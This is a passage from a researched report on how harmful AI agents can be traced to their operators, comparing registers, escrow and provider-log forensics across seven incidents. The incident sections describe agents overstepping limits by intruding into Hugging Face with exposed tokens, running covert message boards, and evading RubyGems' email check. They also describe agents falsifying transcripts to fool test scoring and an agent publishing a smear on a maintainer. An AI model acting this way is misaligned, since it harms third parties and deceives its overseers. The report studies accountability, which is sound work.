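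HANSARD's top tier is demanding. In Marta's case, the phone company's subscriber record might be enough for the police to find out whose number it was, but under HANSARD nobody could name the firm as responsible until reruns had established the cause and a second organisation's witness had confirmed it. Reruns would be impossible with many hosted models, because the provider may change the model without notice. This caution makes sense when agents from five companies are interacting, but in a simple case it could protect the person responsible.

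Nobody has yet shown that HANSARD works. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and report no tests. They have not calibrated ρ or measured how much five recording points would slow a system down or how much computing power they would use, and they call the validity of the reruns the largest gap. The delegation tokens are also a proposal, although the sign-in protocols they build on are widely used.

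### Objections from both sides

Supporters of public registers can object that escrow makes victims depend on a gatekeeper. Anyone with an agent's ID can look up its operator in a public register, but under escrow they have to persuade the record holder to release the name. That holder may be slow, in another country, or paid by the operators whose names it keeps. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and on what conditions.

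They also describe a private gatekeeper that failed, though their point is about certifying agents. TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and one study found that its certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A hosting company deciding whether to expose its own paying customer has a similar conflict of interest. A public body could hold the names instead, with deadlines and a right of appeal. Marta would lose little if escrow replaced a public register, since she has no agent ID to look up in either.

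Supporters of forensics can make the opposite complaint, that compulsory records recreate registration. If every provider must verify every customer, the florist must in effect register with a model company. The complaint is fair for universal identity checks, but much less so for a duty to keep logs, which providers can meet without the florist doing anything. Logs do raise a privacy problem because they contain what people wrote, and courts would need rules for opening them.

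Delegation records also accumulate, and South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider handling every sign-in could track an agent across services and become "a potential single point of surveillance". Giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service would reduce the problem but complicate the system.

Strict requirements may also make agents harder to track. Otsuka and colleagues describe companies that block any agent without official credentials, whose employees then run their agents through unlogged channels. They say strict rules make this unavoidable, but they don't measure how often it happens. They suggest asking for strong credentials only where the risk is high. For the florist, that could mean no check until the agent starts making payments or contacting strangers.

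### How much of this exists

In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (November 2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues considered secure identities for agents, IDs for individual instances, and systems of explicit permissions with auditable logs. They judged that all of these were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would be effective or practical at scale. Cost, compatibility with existing systems and resistance to tampering were still open problems.

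By April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues could cite some working systems. The payments company Block was using a full set of identity standards in production, including one that checks a running program before giving it a short-lived credential. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, had added support for OAuth. Google's protocol for communication between agents let each agent publish a signed card describing itself, although no outsider checks the card's contents.

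These systems mostly help a company or service decide which software to let in. None is an escrow service to which a stranger like Marta could take a complaint. The draft standard for tracing longer chains of delegation was unfinished, and its security considerations section read "TODO Security". In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

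## How recent AI incidents were actually traced

The incidents below were traced when two companies compared their evidence, outside researchers recognised a pattern, the model provider searched its own records, or the person responsible came forward. In none of them did anyone find the responsible party by looking an agent up in a register. A register of phone companies did help in an older case, a 2024 phone campaign that used a cloned voice.

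### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Staff could tell that the agent worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, and that it seemed to be built on a tool for security research. They did not know which model it used, but it could have been a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

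Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of this detail came from the agent's own logs. The agent had taken over a sandbox that somebody else had left open to the internet and launched its attack from there. While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from that sandbox, then matched them with records from its own platform.

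The responders also had trouble getting an AI to help them read the evidence. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Anthropic's models refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. The team instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

After all this, Hugging Face still did not know whose agent it was, though it had learned a lot about what the agent had done. The obvious leads pointed to other victims, so relying on them would have meant accusing the wrong people. The agent launched the attack from a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. It kept stolen data in a stranger's storage account and got into Hugging Face with access tokens that the site's users had accidentally exposed online.

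### How the two companies made the match

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an OpenAI employee contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave.

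On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, an internal server from which agents could download software packages. OpenAI's responders linked the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and found that the agents had been using an outside storage account. The account contained Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the responders asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

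Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. The identification came seven days after the attack ended and eleven days after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline.

The hostname was the strongest of the three clues, because outsiders would have little reason to mention an internal OpenAI server. Many people can end up with the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI wrote only that the matching credentials made it "possible" the two companies were investigating the same incident. The password to the storage account had leaked publicly, so two unrelated intruders could have used it. OpenAI could also check the connection against its agents' records.

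The credentials worked much like the exact-text canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose, since the same unusual strings appeared in both the victim's and the provider's records. But nobody had planted them for this purpose or searched for them systematically, and the match came from a routine request to cancel some passwords. Once Hugging Face had replaced the credentials, it could have sent the old ones to every large AI developer with little risk and asked each to search its agents' records. If the developers had been ready to answer, this might have revealed the link to OpenAI within hours.

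OpenAI also had the records it needed to work out earlier what its agents were doing, but it had not put them together. Agents began leaving each other messages on the Artifactory server in May, and an internal team noticed this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July other responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

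### Which of the agents did it

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

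According to Willison, the agents posted to this board through a part of the Artifactory server that required no login, so investigators couldn't tell them apart by account name. But the agents gave themselves names on the board, which let the investigators follow individuals. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. Another, JAN183411, was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

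The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and Wijk and colleagues found small substitutions of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents did this to fool the software that scored the test. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents never mentioned deceiving people. But an investigator who relied on those transcripts would have been wrong about some of the commands, which is a small, real example of the problem Sardianos and colleagues raised about suspects who write the record.

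The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact information that was not public. The investigators say that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

A register would probably not have helped Hugging Face. The main model was an unreleased prototype in an internal test, and registers of models and deployments generally cover systems that a company offers to others or puts to use. An agent ID would have had to accompany each request, but these agents used other people's access tokens and left OpenAI's network by a route the company did not know about. A directory of contacts at each developer would have been more useful, if those contacts had a duty to search the developer's logs.

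No court has decided what OpenAI owes anyone for the attack. By September, fifteen state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve evidence, according to 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), and California's lawsuit is less than a month old.

### What outsiders found in public

*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forman, Kharlov and colleagues, 2026) describes how people with no access to either company's logs found much of the evidence on the open internet two months after the attack. On 11 September, the founders of Parse, a small company, learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They looked through public services that scan web addresses and noticed a dozen short links, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link.

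When the researchers joined the fragments, they found a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain of links mentioned OpenAI's Artifactory server. At first the agents could open web pages but not send data, so they stored their code in almost a million of these links and used other websites to run it. The researchers spent two weeks collecting links from the period of the attack and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code.

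Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence. It already knew that the agents used link shorteners, but it did not know about these links, which had been public since July. The discovery did not change the conclusion about who was responsible, but it suggests that outsiders could have found a connection to OpenAI without either company's help if they had known where to look and what an obscure server name meant.

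Other outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, dated the activity to 13 May and found that the agents had used two accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's August report had mentioned an agent using one exposed token that day to look for a biology file. 凤凰网 reports that neither OpenAI nor the researchers found a link to the July attack, and that OpenAI says it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found.

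李 reports in *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* that two outside experts reviewed the evidence and agreed that it fitted what they knew of OpenAI's agents. Such a resemblance is useful evidence only after someone has firmly traced an earlier case.

### A wiki full of spam and a flood of packages

The people who ran DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, had even less information to work with than Hugging Face. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and removed it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week in mid-June. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early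 July.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have recognised the edits as the work of its agents until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 September, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) published about 18,000 posts in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. In these posts, agents had shared answers to web-research tasks and identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

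OpenAI may have known much sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company's IP addresses visited the wiki just before the activity stopped, and concludes that it had found the messages and chose not to disclose them. If that is right, OpenAI knew in June that it was responsible, and the public did not find out until September. A legal duty to notify victims might have shortened that delay, but better forensic methods would not have.

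The same researchers then solved an older case. On 11 and 12 May, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. At the time, the incident looked like an attack on the site's engineers and staff, and Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described it that way. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose. The packages collected information from the websites of British local councils, which was already public.

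On 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. The attribution relied mainly on the packages themselves, which were still public. A detector classified the packages tested as entirely AI-written. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author. The tasks and techniques also resembled those on the German wiki.

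A prankster could have put "oai" in a package name to embarrass OpenAI, and anybody could have produced the AI-written code. Willison (2026) finds the resemblance to the wiki more convincing than either clue, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. This attribution was therefore possible in September but would have been little more than a guess in May.

Willison also points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own logs or found it and said nothing. Press reports support the first explanation. People familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's staff only realised their agents were responsible when the Nightingale Collective, a safety group whose members include Von Arx, discovered the activity, according to 凤凰网. Most of the package names were odd strings the agents had chosen, so if RubyGems had sent a list of them to the main model providers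 in May, OpenAI could simply have searched its logs for exact matches. RubyGems had no reason to ask, since the attack looked at the time like the work of ordinary criminals.

A register of agents might have helped at RubyGems only if the site had refused uploads from anyone without a verified identity. The site required new users to confirm an email address, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents got around this check. The wiki had no such check, and its moderator would have had no ID to look up.

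### The agent called MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character.

Shambaugh knew more about the agent than most victims do. He knew the name it used, MJ Rathbun, and could see its blog and its account on GitHub, where programmers share code. He also knew that it ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined. None of this identified its owner, because anyone can install OpenClaw on their own machine and open accounts under an invented name.

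Shambaugh asked the public for help, and a reader showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Few people could keep that up, so Shambaugh took it as good evidence that the agent was acting by itself. He also looked for clues in the times of day it was active, but much of its work consisted of replies to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

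The analysis therefore helped determine whether an AI did it but did not identify the agent's owner. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and suggested they prove ownership by sending him a unique code and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts.

About six days after the attack appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator said the agent got very little supervision and was not instructed to attack anyone.

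The operator posted this statement on the agent's blog, which shows that the writer controlled the agent's accounts but not that the story is true. The confession shortened the search, but it did not settle whether the operator had directed the attack, which mattered most for blame. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, so he relied on his own judgement. He put the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator had ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a person had only pretended to be an AI at 5%. One of his clues was that the agent's posts used straight apostrophes while the operator's statement used curly ones, which suggested that a person had written the statement in a word processor.

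A canary search might have worked even with several providers. The agent read comments on GitHub, so an investigator could have planted a canary there, and a match at any one provider might have led to the operator's account. But splitting the work among them would have made it harder to reconstruct why the agent wrote the attack.

But a canary in a public comment would also have flagged bystanders. Once the story spread, many people asked chatbots to read about the case, and each chatbot might have passed the canary to its provider. Something similar seems to have happened to Shambaugh. When he asked chatbots about the affair, some of them ended the conversation. Readers of The Shamblog suggested that people had filled the agent's pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to answer.

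A voluntary register would have missed an operator who was careful to stay anonymous. Shambaugh called for rules to make agents traceable to their owners and for platforms to enforce them. If GitHub had held a verified name for every account that ran an agent, it could have contacted this operator on the first day. It would still have needed a way to tell which accounts belonged to agents, though this one was openly identified as an agent's.

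### Two cases that began with the provider's records

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how hackers used Anthropic's Claude models to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

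Some targets may have first learned of the attack from Anthropic's warning. Their logs would have contained web requests and login attempts from machines the attackers controlled, with nothing to connect this activity to Claude. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to Claude, in which they pretended to be security professionals running authorised tests.

Identifying the accounts was easier than identifying who was behind them. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a group backed by the Chinese state was responsible, but it did not publish the technical details that outsiders would need to check this last and most serious step in the attribution. A register would probably have contained either no entry for this operation or a false one, since people who posed as a security firm to the model could have done the same to a registrar.

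In the much smaller Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. The police had only an unreliable tip, which was marked as spam. Anthropic traced the tip to its own model and disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

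According to Fortune, the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Once somebody at the company examined the right records, there was little doubt that the agent was Anthropic's. A register would have helped only if the police form had required agents to identify themselves and the agent had complied. That seems more plausible here than in the espionage case, because Anthropic had no wish to hide its tests and could have built an ID into them.

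### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved. Besides this false number, voters had a recording and the time of the call.

Different organizations traced the audio and the calls. Pindrop, a voice-security company, concluded within days that the audio had probably come from ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs then suspended an account. An industry group that traces illegal calls worked backwards through the phone companies. In this process, each company looks up the call in its records and names the company that handed it over, until they reach the customer who placed it. By 6 February, sixteen days after the calls, New Hampshire's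 attorney general had publicly named a Texas company, Life Corporation, as their source.

Caller attestation helped trace these calls. American phone companies attach a digital signature to calls showing how sure they are that the caller is allowed to use the number shown. Lingo Telecom had wrongly signed these calls at the highest level, but the signature still showed which company had vouched for them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also requires phone companies to register with it, forbids others to accept calls directly from unregistered companies, and expects prompt answers to tracing requests.

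The phone records showed only which businesses had placed the calls. In late February, a magician from New Orleans told NBC News that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him to make the recording. Kramer then admitted responsibility for the calls.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo paid $1 million to settle its part of the case. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all the criminal charges in June 2025, even though he had confessed.

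Of these cases, this one comes closest to the combined approach, in which records are made in advance and opened after harm. The callers never had to register, but the intermediaries had to identify themselves, sign the calls they passed on and answer questions afterwards. Hugging Face and RubyGems had nobody comparable to ask, because model providers have no shared contact list and no duty to answer a victim's tracing request.

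### The cases nobody solved

These incidents make tracing look more successful than it is. Journalists and researchers can write a detailed account once they know who was responsible, but an attack by an unknown party often gets a few lines or none. Suppose investigators solve 20 of 100 incidents, and the press covers 15 of the solved ones and 5 of the others. Three-quarters of the published cases would then be solved, compared with one-fifth of all incidents.

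The German wiki and RubyGems cases show that an unsolved AI incident can go unrecognized as one. For months, the first was taken for a spam problem and the second for a puzzling campaign by unknown criminals, so neither would have appeared in a list of AI incidents. Researchers found them because they had learned what to look for from the Hugging Face attack, and each discovery made the next one easier. This also helps explain why so many of the known cases involve OpenAI. Agents from a company that nobody was investigating, or agents that did not write "oai" on their work, would have been harder to notice.

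The traced cases also overrepresent people and companies that disclosed their own involvement. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, Kramer admitted what he had done, and Anthropic and OpenAI published reports about themselves. Someone who had deliberately used an agent to ruin a person's reputation would have had good reason to keep quiet, and Shambaugh's methods would not have found them. A company that reviews its records and publishes the results can also look worse than one that does neither.

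Incident databases could help correct this by counting how often the developer or deployer remains unknown. No one seems to have published such a count. The AI Incident Database lists six reports on the MJ Rathbun case alone, but it only includes incidents that somebody noticed and wrote about, so a count of its entries would still miss attacks that everyone took for ordinary spam.

The table compares the seven cases. Times run from the start of the harmful activity to the identification of its source, except where noted.

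| Incident | What the victim could see | Who identified the source, and how | Time | Would a register have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 17,600 actions, but not the model or its owner | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by matching credentials, a hostname and a storage account | 11 days | Probably not, though a list of contacts at AI developers might have |
| German wiki, May to July 2026 | Thousands of spam edits | Outside researchers, from the agents' posts; OpenAI may have known in June | Over three months | No, since the wiki checked nobody's identity |
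| RubyGems, May 2026 | Thousands of strange packages | Outside researchers, from package names and a resemblance to the wiki case | Four months | Only if the site had refused unverified uploads |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | A GitHub account, a blog and an invented name | The operator, who confessed but remains anonymous | About six days | Only if GitHub had held a verified name |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Intrusion attempts with no visible link to Claude | Anthropic, from its account records and evidence it did not publish | Ten days from detection | Unlikely, since the attackers used a false identity |
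| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | A false tip, marked as spam | Anthropic, in a review of its own models' actions | About two months | Perhaps, if the form had asked for an agent ID |
| New Hampshire robocall, January 2024 | A recording and a false number | Phone companies and officials traced the calls; a witness named the man behind them | 16 days for the company, about five weeks for the man | Yes, a register of phone companies did |

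## How many systems each approach can reach

Supporters of registers say a legal duty to register can reach nearly every system that matters, because the companies behind the most capable agents have offices, bank accounts and reputations to lose. Critics say registers list only the people who were willing to cooperate. Several governments have kept lists of their own algorithms for years, so both claims can now be compared with some figures.

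### What existing registers have achieved

The Dutch national register has the fullest published figures. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (July 2025) reported that more than half of municipalities had registered no algorithms. The same was true of more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks at some distance from ministers. The authority, which regulates data protection and coordinates the supervision of AI, called for a legal duty to register.

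By 5 June 2026 the register had grown to 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 organisations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Just under 200 of the 342 municipalities had published descriptions, as had 11 of the 12 provinces but only 2 of the 25 regional health services. Some of the bodies that had published nothing may have no algorithms worth listing. Only 41 of the descriptions cover high-risk AI systems, and many others describe simple decision rules without AI.

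A municipality counts as taking part once it has published a single entry. Amsterdam has 69 entries and many towns have one or two, which may or may not cover every algorithm they use. An August 2025 letter to parliament, Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), gives totals for a few government bodies. The agency that runs business subsidies had searched its systems, found 38 algorithms and published 9 of them. Not all 38 needed an entry, since the government gives priority to high-risk systems and to "impactful" algorithms, which significantly affect people. Two bodies dealing with earthquake damage in Groningen had ten impactful algorithms between them and had published five. The minister blamed a shortage of technical staff and warned that the totals would keep changing as agencies redesigned algorithms or stopped using them.

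American federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since a presidential order of December 2020. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had filed inventories, listing about 1,200 current and planned uses. The other three reported no AI uses. Only 5 of the 20 inventories gave complete information for every use, and two included systems that turned out not to be AI.

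The British government made its algorithmic transparency records compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records online in January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the tools that departments use, so the percentage with records is unknown. But in a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 32 of the 87 government bodies that replied had already deployed AI.

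All these figures concern public bodies, which have little reason to hide and are easy for a government to find. The critics may be too generous when they say that registers list the cooperative, because these registers missed many cooperative organisations. The American example gives some support to the case for registration, since nearly every agency filed something with an order in force, although most of the filings had gaps. A duty to register may be better at getting organisations onto a list than at making their entries complete.

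Supporters of registration can also cite the American register of phone companies, which helped trace the New Hampshire robocall. A phone company that stays off that register loses business, while a Dutch municipality that doesn't register faces no comparable penalty. An agent register could work like the phone register if hosting companies or large platforms refused unregistered agents, but it would then reach only agents that needed those services.

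### How many agents identify themselves

Even a complete register would not help Marta unless the agent showed her something she could look up. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Its findings on identification include the following.

| Documented practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
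| Sends web traffic that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Has no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |

Staufer and colleagues looked for unique identifiers in the same part of the review but do not report separately how many agents have one. The closest example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the agent that signs its requests. A website can tell from the signature which product sent a request but not which user, so OpenAI would still have to find the account in its own records.

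A published name alone is weaker evidence. Anthropic documents the names its Claude software uses on the web but does not publish fixed addresses for it, so a website cannot check by address whether a visitor with that name is genuine. Makers of business agents usually leave disclosure to the customer. In Marta's case, the debt-collection firm would have decided whether to tell her that software was writing to her.

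Staufer and colleagues read documentation and did not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even though their public documentation doesn't mention it. The selection also favours popular products and large companies, and leaves out agents that companies use only internally, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Still, a legal duty would reach these 30 products more easily than almost any others. Supporters could fairly argue that the figures are low because there is no such duty, and that OpenAI has already shown that signing is practical.

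### How much agent activity passes through a provider

A search of provider logs can find only agents whose model calls go through a provider. Nobody seems to have published the share of agent activity that runs on hosted models, for 2026 or any earlier year. The available numbers measure related things and support different conclusions.

Tracing has an advantage with commercial products. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so requests to three companies would cover most of them. But the index stops at the end of 2025, before the surge of interest in OpenClaw. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes tests in which OpenClaw ran on open-weight models served from the same machine, so no model provider would have had a log of those runs.

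Surveys of developers suggest wider use of open models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. The share beyond the reach of tracing may be lower or higher than 29%, because many developers rent open-weight models from a hosting company, as the debt-collection firm did, while some of those who use both kinds probably run the open ones themselves. Only 51% of the developers who used open models had any in production, and they often complained about the work of deploying and maintaining them.

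Renting is common. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the traffic that could be sorted into open and closed, according to the investor Tunguz. All of that traffic went through somebody else's servers. But OpenRouter's figures don't cover what people run at home or in their own data centres, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out, and small models suit that kind of use.

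For self-hosted models, the best evidence comes from scanning the internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for serving open-weight models. They found 152,137 addresses in total. On the last day, 16,059 were reachable, 53% more than on the first.

These figures do not count agents. The scan misses properly secured computers and can count a computer several times if its address changes. It also doesn't show whether a model is running an agent or answering its owner's questions. Some of the machines may not be running a model at all, because Ollama can pass requests to cloud models, as *OllamaDrama* (2026) notes. The figures show that self-hosting is common and growing, but not its share of the total.

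Someone who runs their own model may still leave a record. The five networks with the most observations in the scan all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. An operator who puts a model on a rented server leaves nothing in a model provider's log but still has an account with the hosting company. If investigators learned the server's address, the hosting company could tell them who was paying for it, though probably not what the agent had been told to do.

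An operator who wants the strongest agent still has a reason to use a closed model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test for agents, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9% as of mid-2026, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. That gap matters for breaking into a well-defended company, but much less for sending fourteen threatening text messages, which a small model on an office computer could write.

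### Missing logs, distant providers and split work

A provider's logs can help trace an incident only while the provider still has them, and some providers keep text for 30 days or less. In three of the six recent incidents in which AI agents did the damage (the German wiki, RubyGems and the false police tip), more than 30 days passed before anyone publicly identified the source. Under a 30-day limit, a victim who waited until then to ask for a search would have found the text already deleted.

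The provider must also be willing to search, and investigators may have to ask several providers. Asking three companies is manageable, but asking dozens is much harder, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter offered models from more than 60 in December 2025. Some providers will be in countries where the investigators have no legal power. Five of the 30 agents in the index come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers generally run their own models, so a European police force would need a Chinese company's help to trace those agents.

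Intermediaries add a step to tracing. A gateway such as OpenRouter holds the account with the model provider, and the gateway's records link each request to a customer. If the gateway keeps the text, one search there might cover hundreds of models, which could make tracing easier. Tracing through unofficial resellers is less promising. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to resell access to official models, and found evidence that some supplied a different model from the one they advertised. In those cases, investigators who relied on the advertisement would send their request for records to the wrong company.

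Ordinary businesses now use several models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that more than 70% of the company's customers use three or more. Several of those models may come from one provider, and customers of a monitoring company are probably more technically advanced than most. A single agent can also switch between models. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how OpenClaw can choose a model based on performance, cost or availability.

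Splitting an agent's calls among several providers can weaken a canary search, depending on how much of the conversation each provider receives. Suppose an abuse team plants nine writing habits in its replies and a match requires six. If three providers each receive a third of the conversation, each sees about three habits and none reports a match. If the agent's software sends the whole conversation with every call, all three providers see all nine. An exact-text canary needs to reach only one provider.

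### A worked example

This example considers 100 incidents caused by AI agents. All its numbers are invented except the 79% recall, which Chocron and colleagues measured in their stricter conversation test.

Operators have registered the agents in 60% of the incidents. Half of the registered agents show the victim an ID, and 90% of the entries are accurate. The register therefore leads to the right operator in

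0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27

or 27% of incidents. Meanwhile, 80% of the agents run on hosted models, providers still have the logs for 90% of those, and a search finds 79% of the sessions it looks for. Tracing therefore finds

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.57

or 57%. If the gaps in the two methods are independent, both fail in 0.73 × 0.43 = 0.31 of incidents, so at least one succeeds in about 69%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

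| Assumption | Register | Tracing | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 27% | 57% | 69% |
| Every operator registers | 45% | 57% | 76% |
| Every registered agent shows the victim an ID | 54% | 57% | 80% |
| Providers have kept only 40% of the logs | 27% | 25% | 45% |
| Investigators can plant text for only half the agents | 27% | 28% | 48% |
| All registered operators use hosted models, but only half of the others do | 27% | 57% | 65% |

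With these numbers, making every registered agent show its ID would help more than making every operator register. Even if a law got every operator to register, the register would still be useless in more than half of incidents.

Tracing's lead is also fragile. The starting figures assume that investigators can always get recognisable text to the agent, which Chocron and colleagues acknowledge is not always possible. If investigators could reach only half the agents, tracing would do about as well as the register. The 57% also includes every incident in which the right session is anywhere on the list of candidates.

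In the last row, each method has the same success rate as at the start, but the same operators tend to escape both. The combined figure falls only from 69% to 65%, but at least one method finds 84% of registered operators, compared with 36% of unregistered ones. People who deliberately avoid registration may also choose to run their own models, which would widen this gap. If the most serious harm came mainly from these people, 65% would be a misleading measure of success.

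### What would settle the matter

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to choose a sample of incidents before anyone knew which ones investigators could solve. They could draw complaints at random from police forces and platforms' abuse teams, then have investigators try both methods on each. For each incident they would record whether the victim saw an ID, whether the register entry was right, which providers searched, whether the logs still existed and whether the search found the correct account.

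In the unsolved cases, nobody would know whether the agent was registered or where its model ran. Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population by comparing two incomplete lists. If investigators traced 27 incidents through the register, 57 through provider logs and 15 through both, the estimated total would be 27 × 57 ÷ 15, or about 103, close to the true total of 100. But this works only if the two methods miss incidents independently. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, about 19 incidents would be on both lists, and the estimate would be only 80, a fifth too low.

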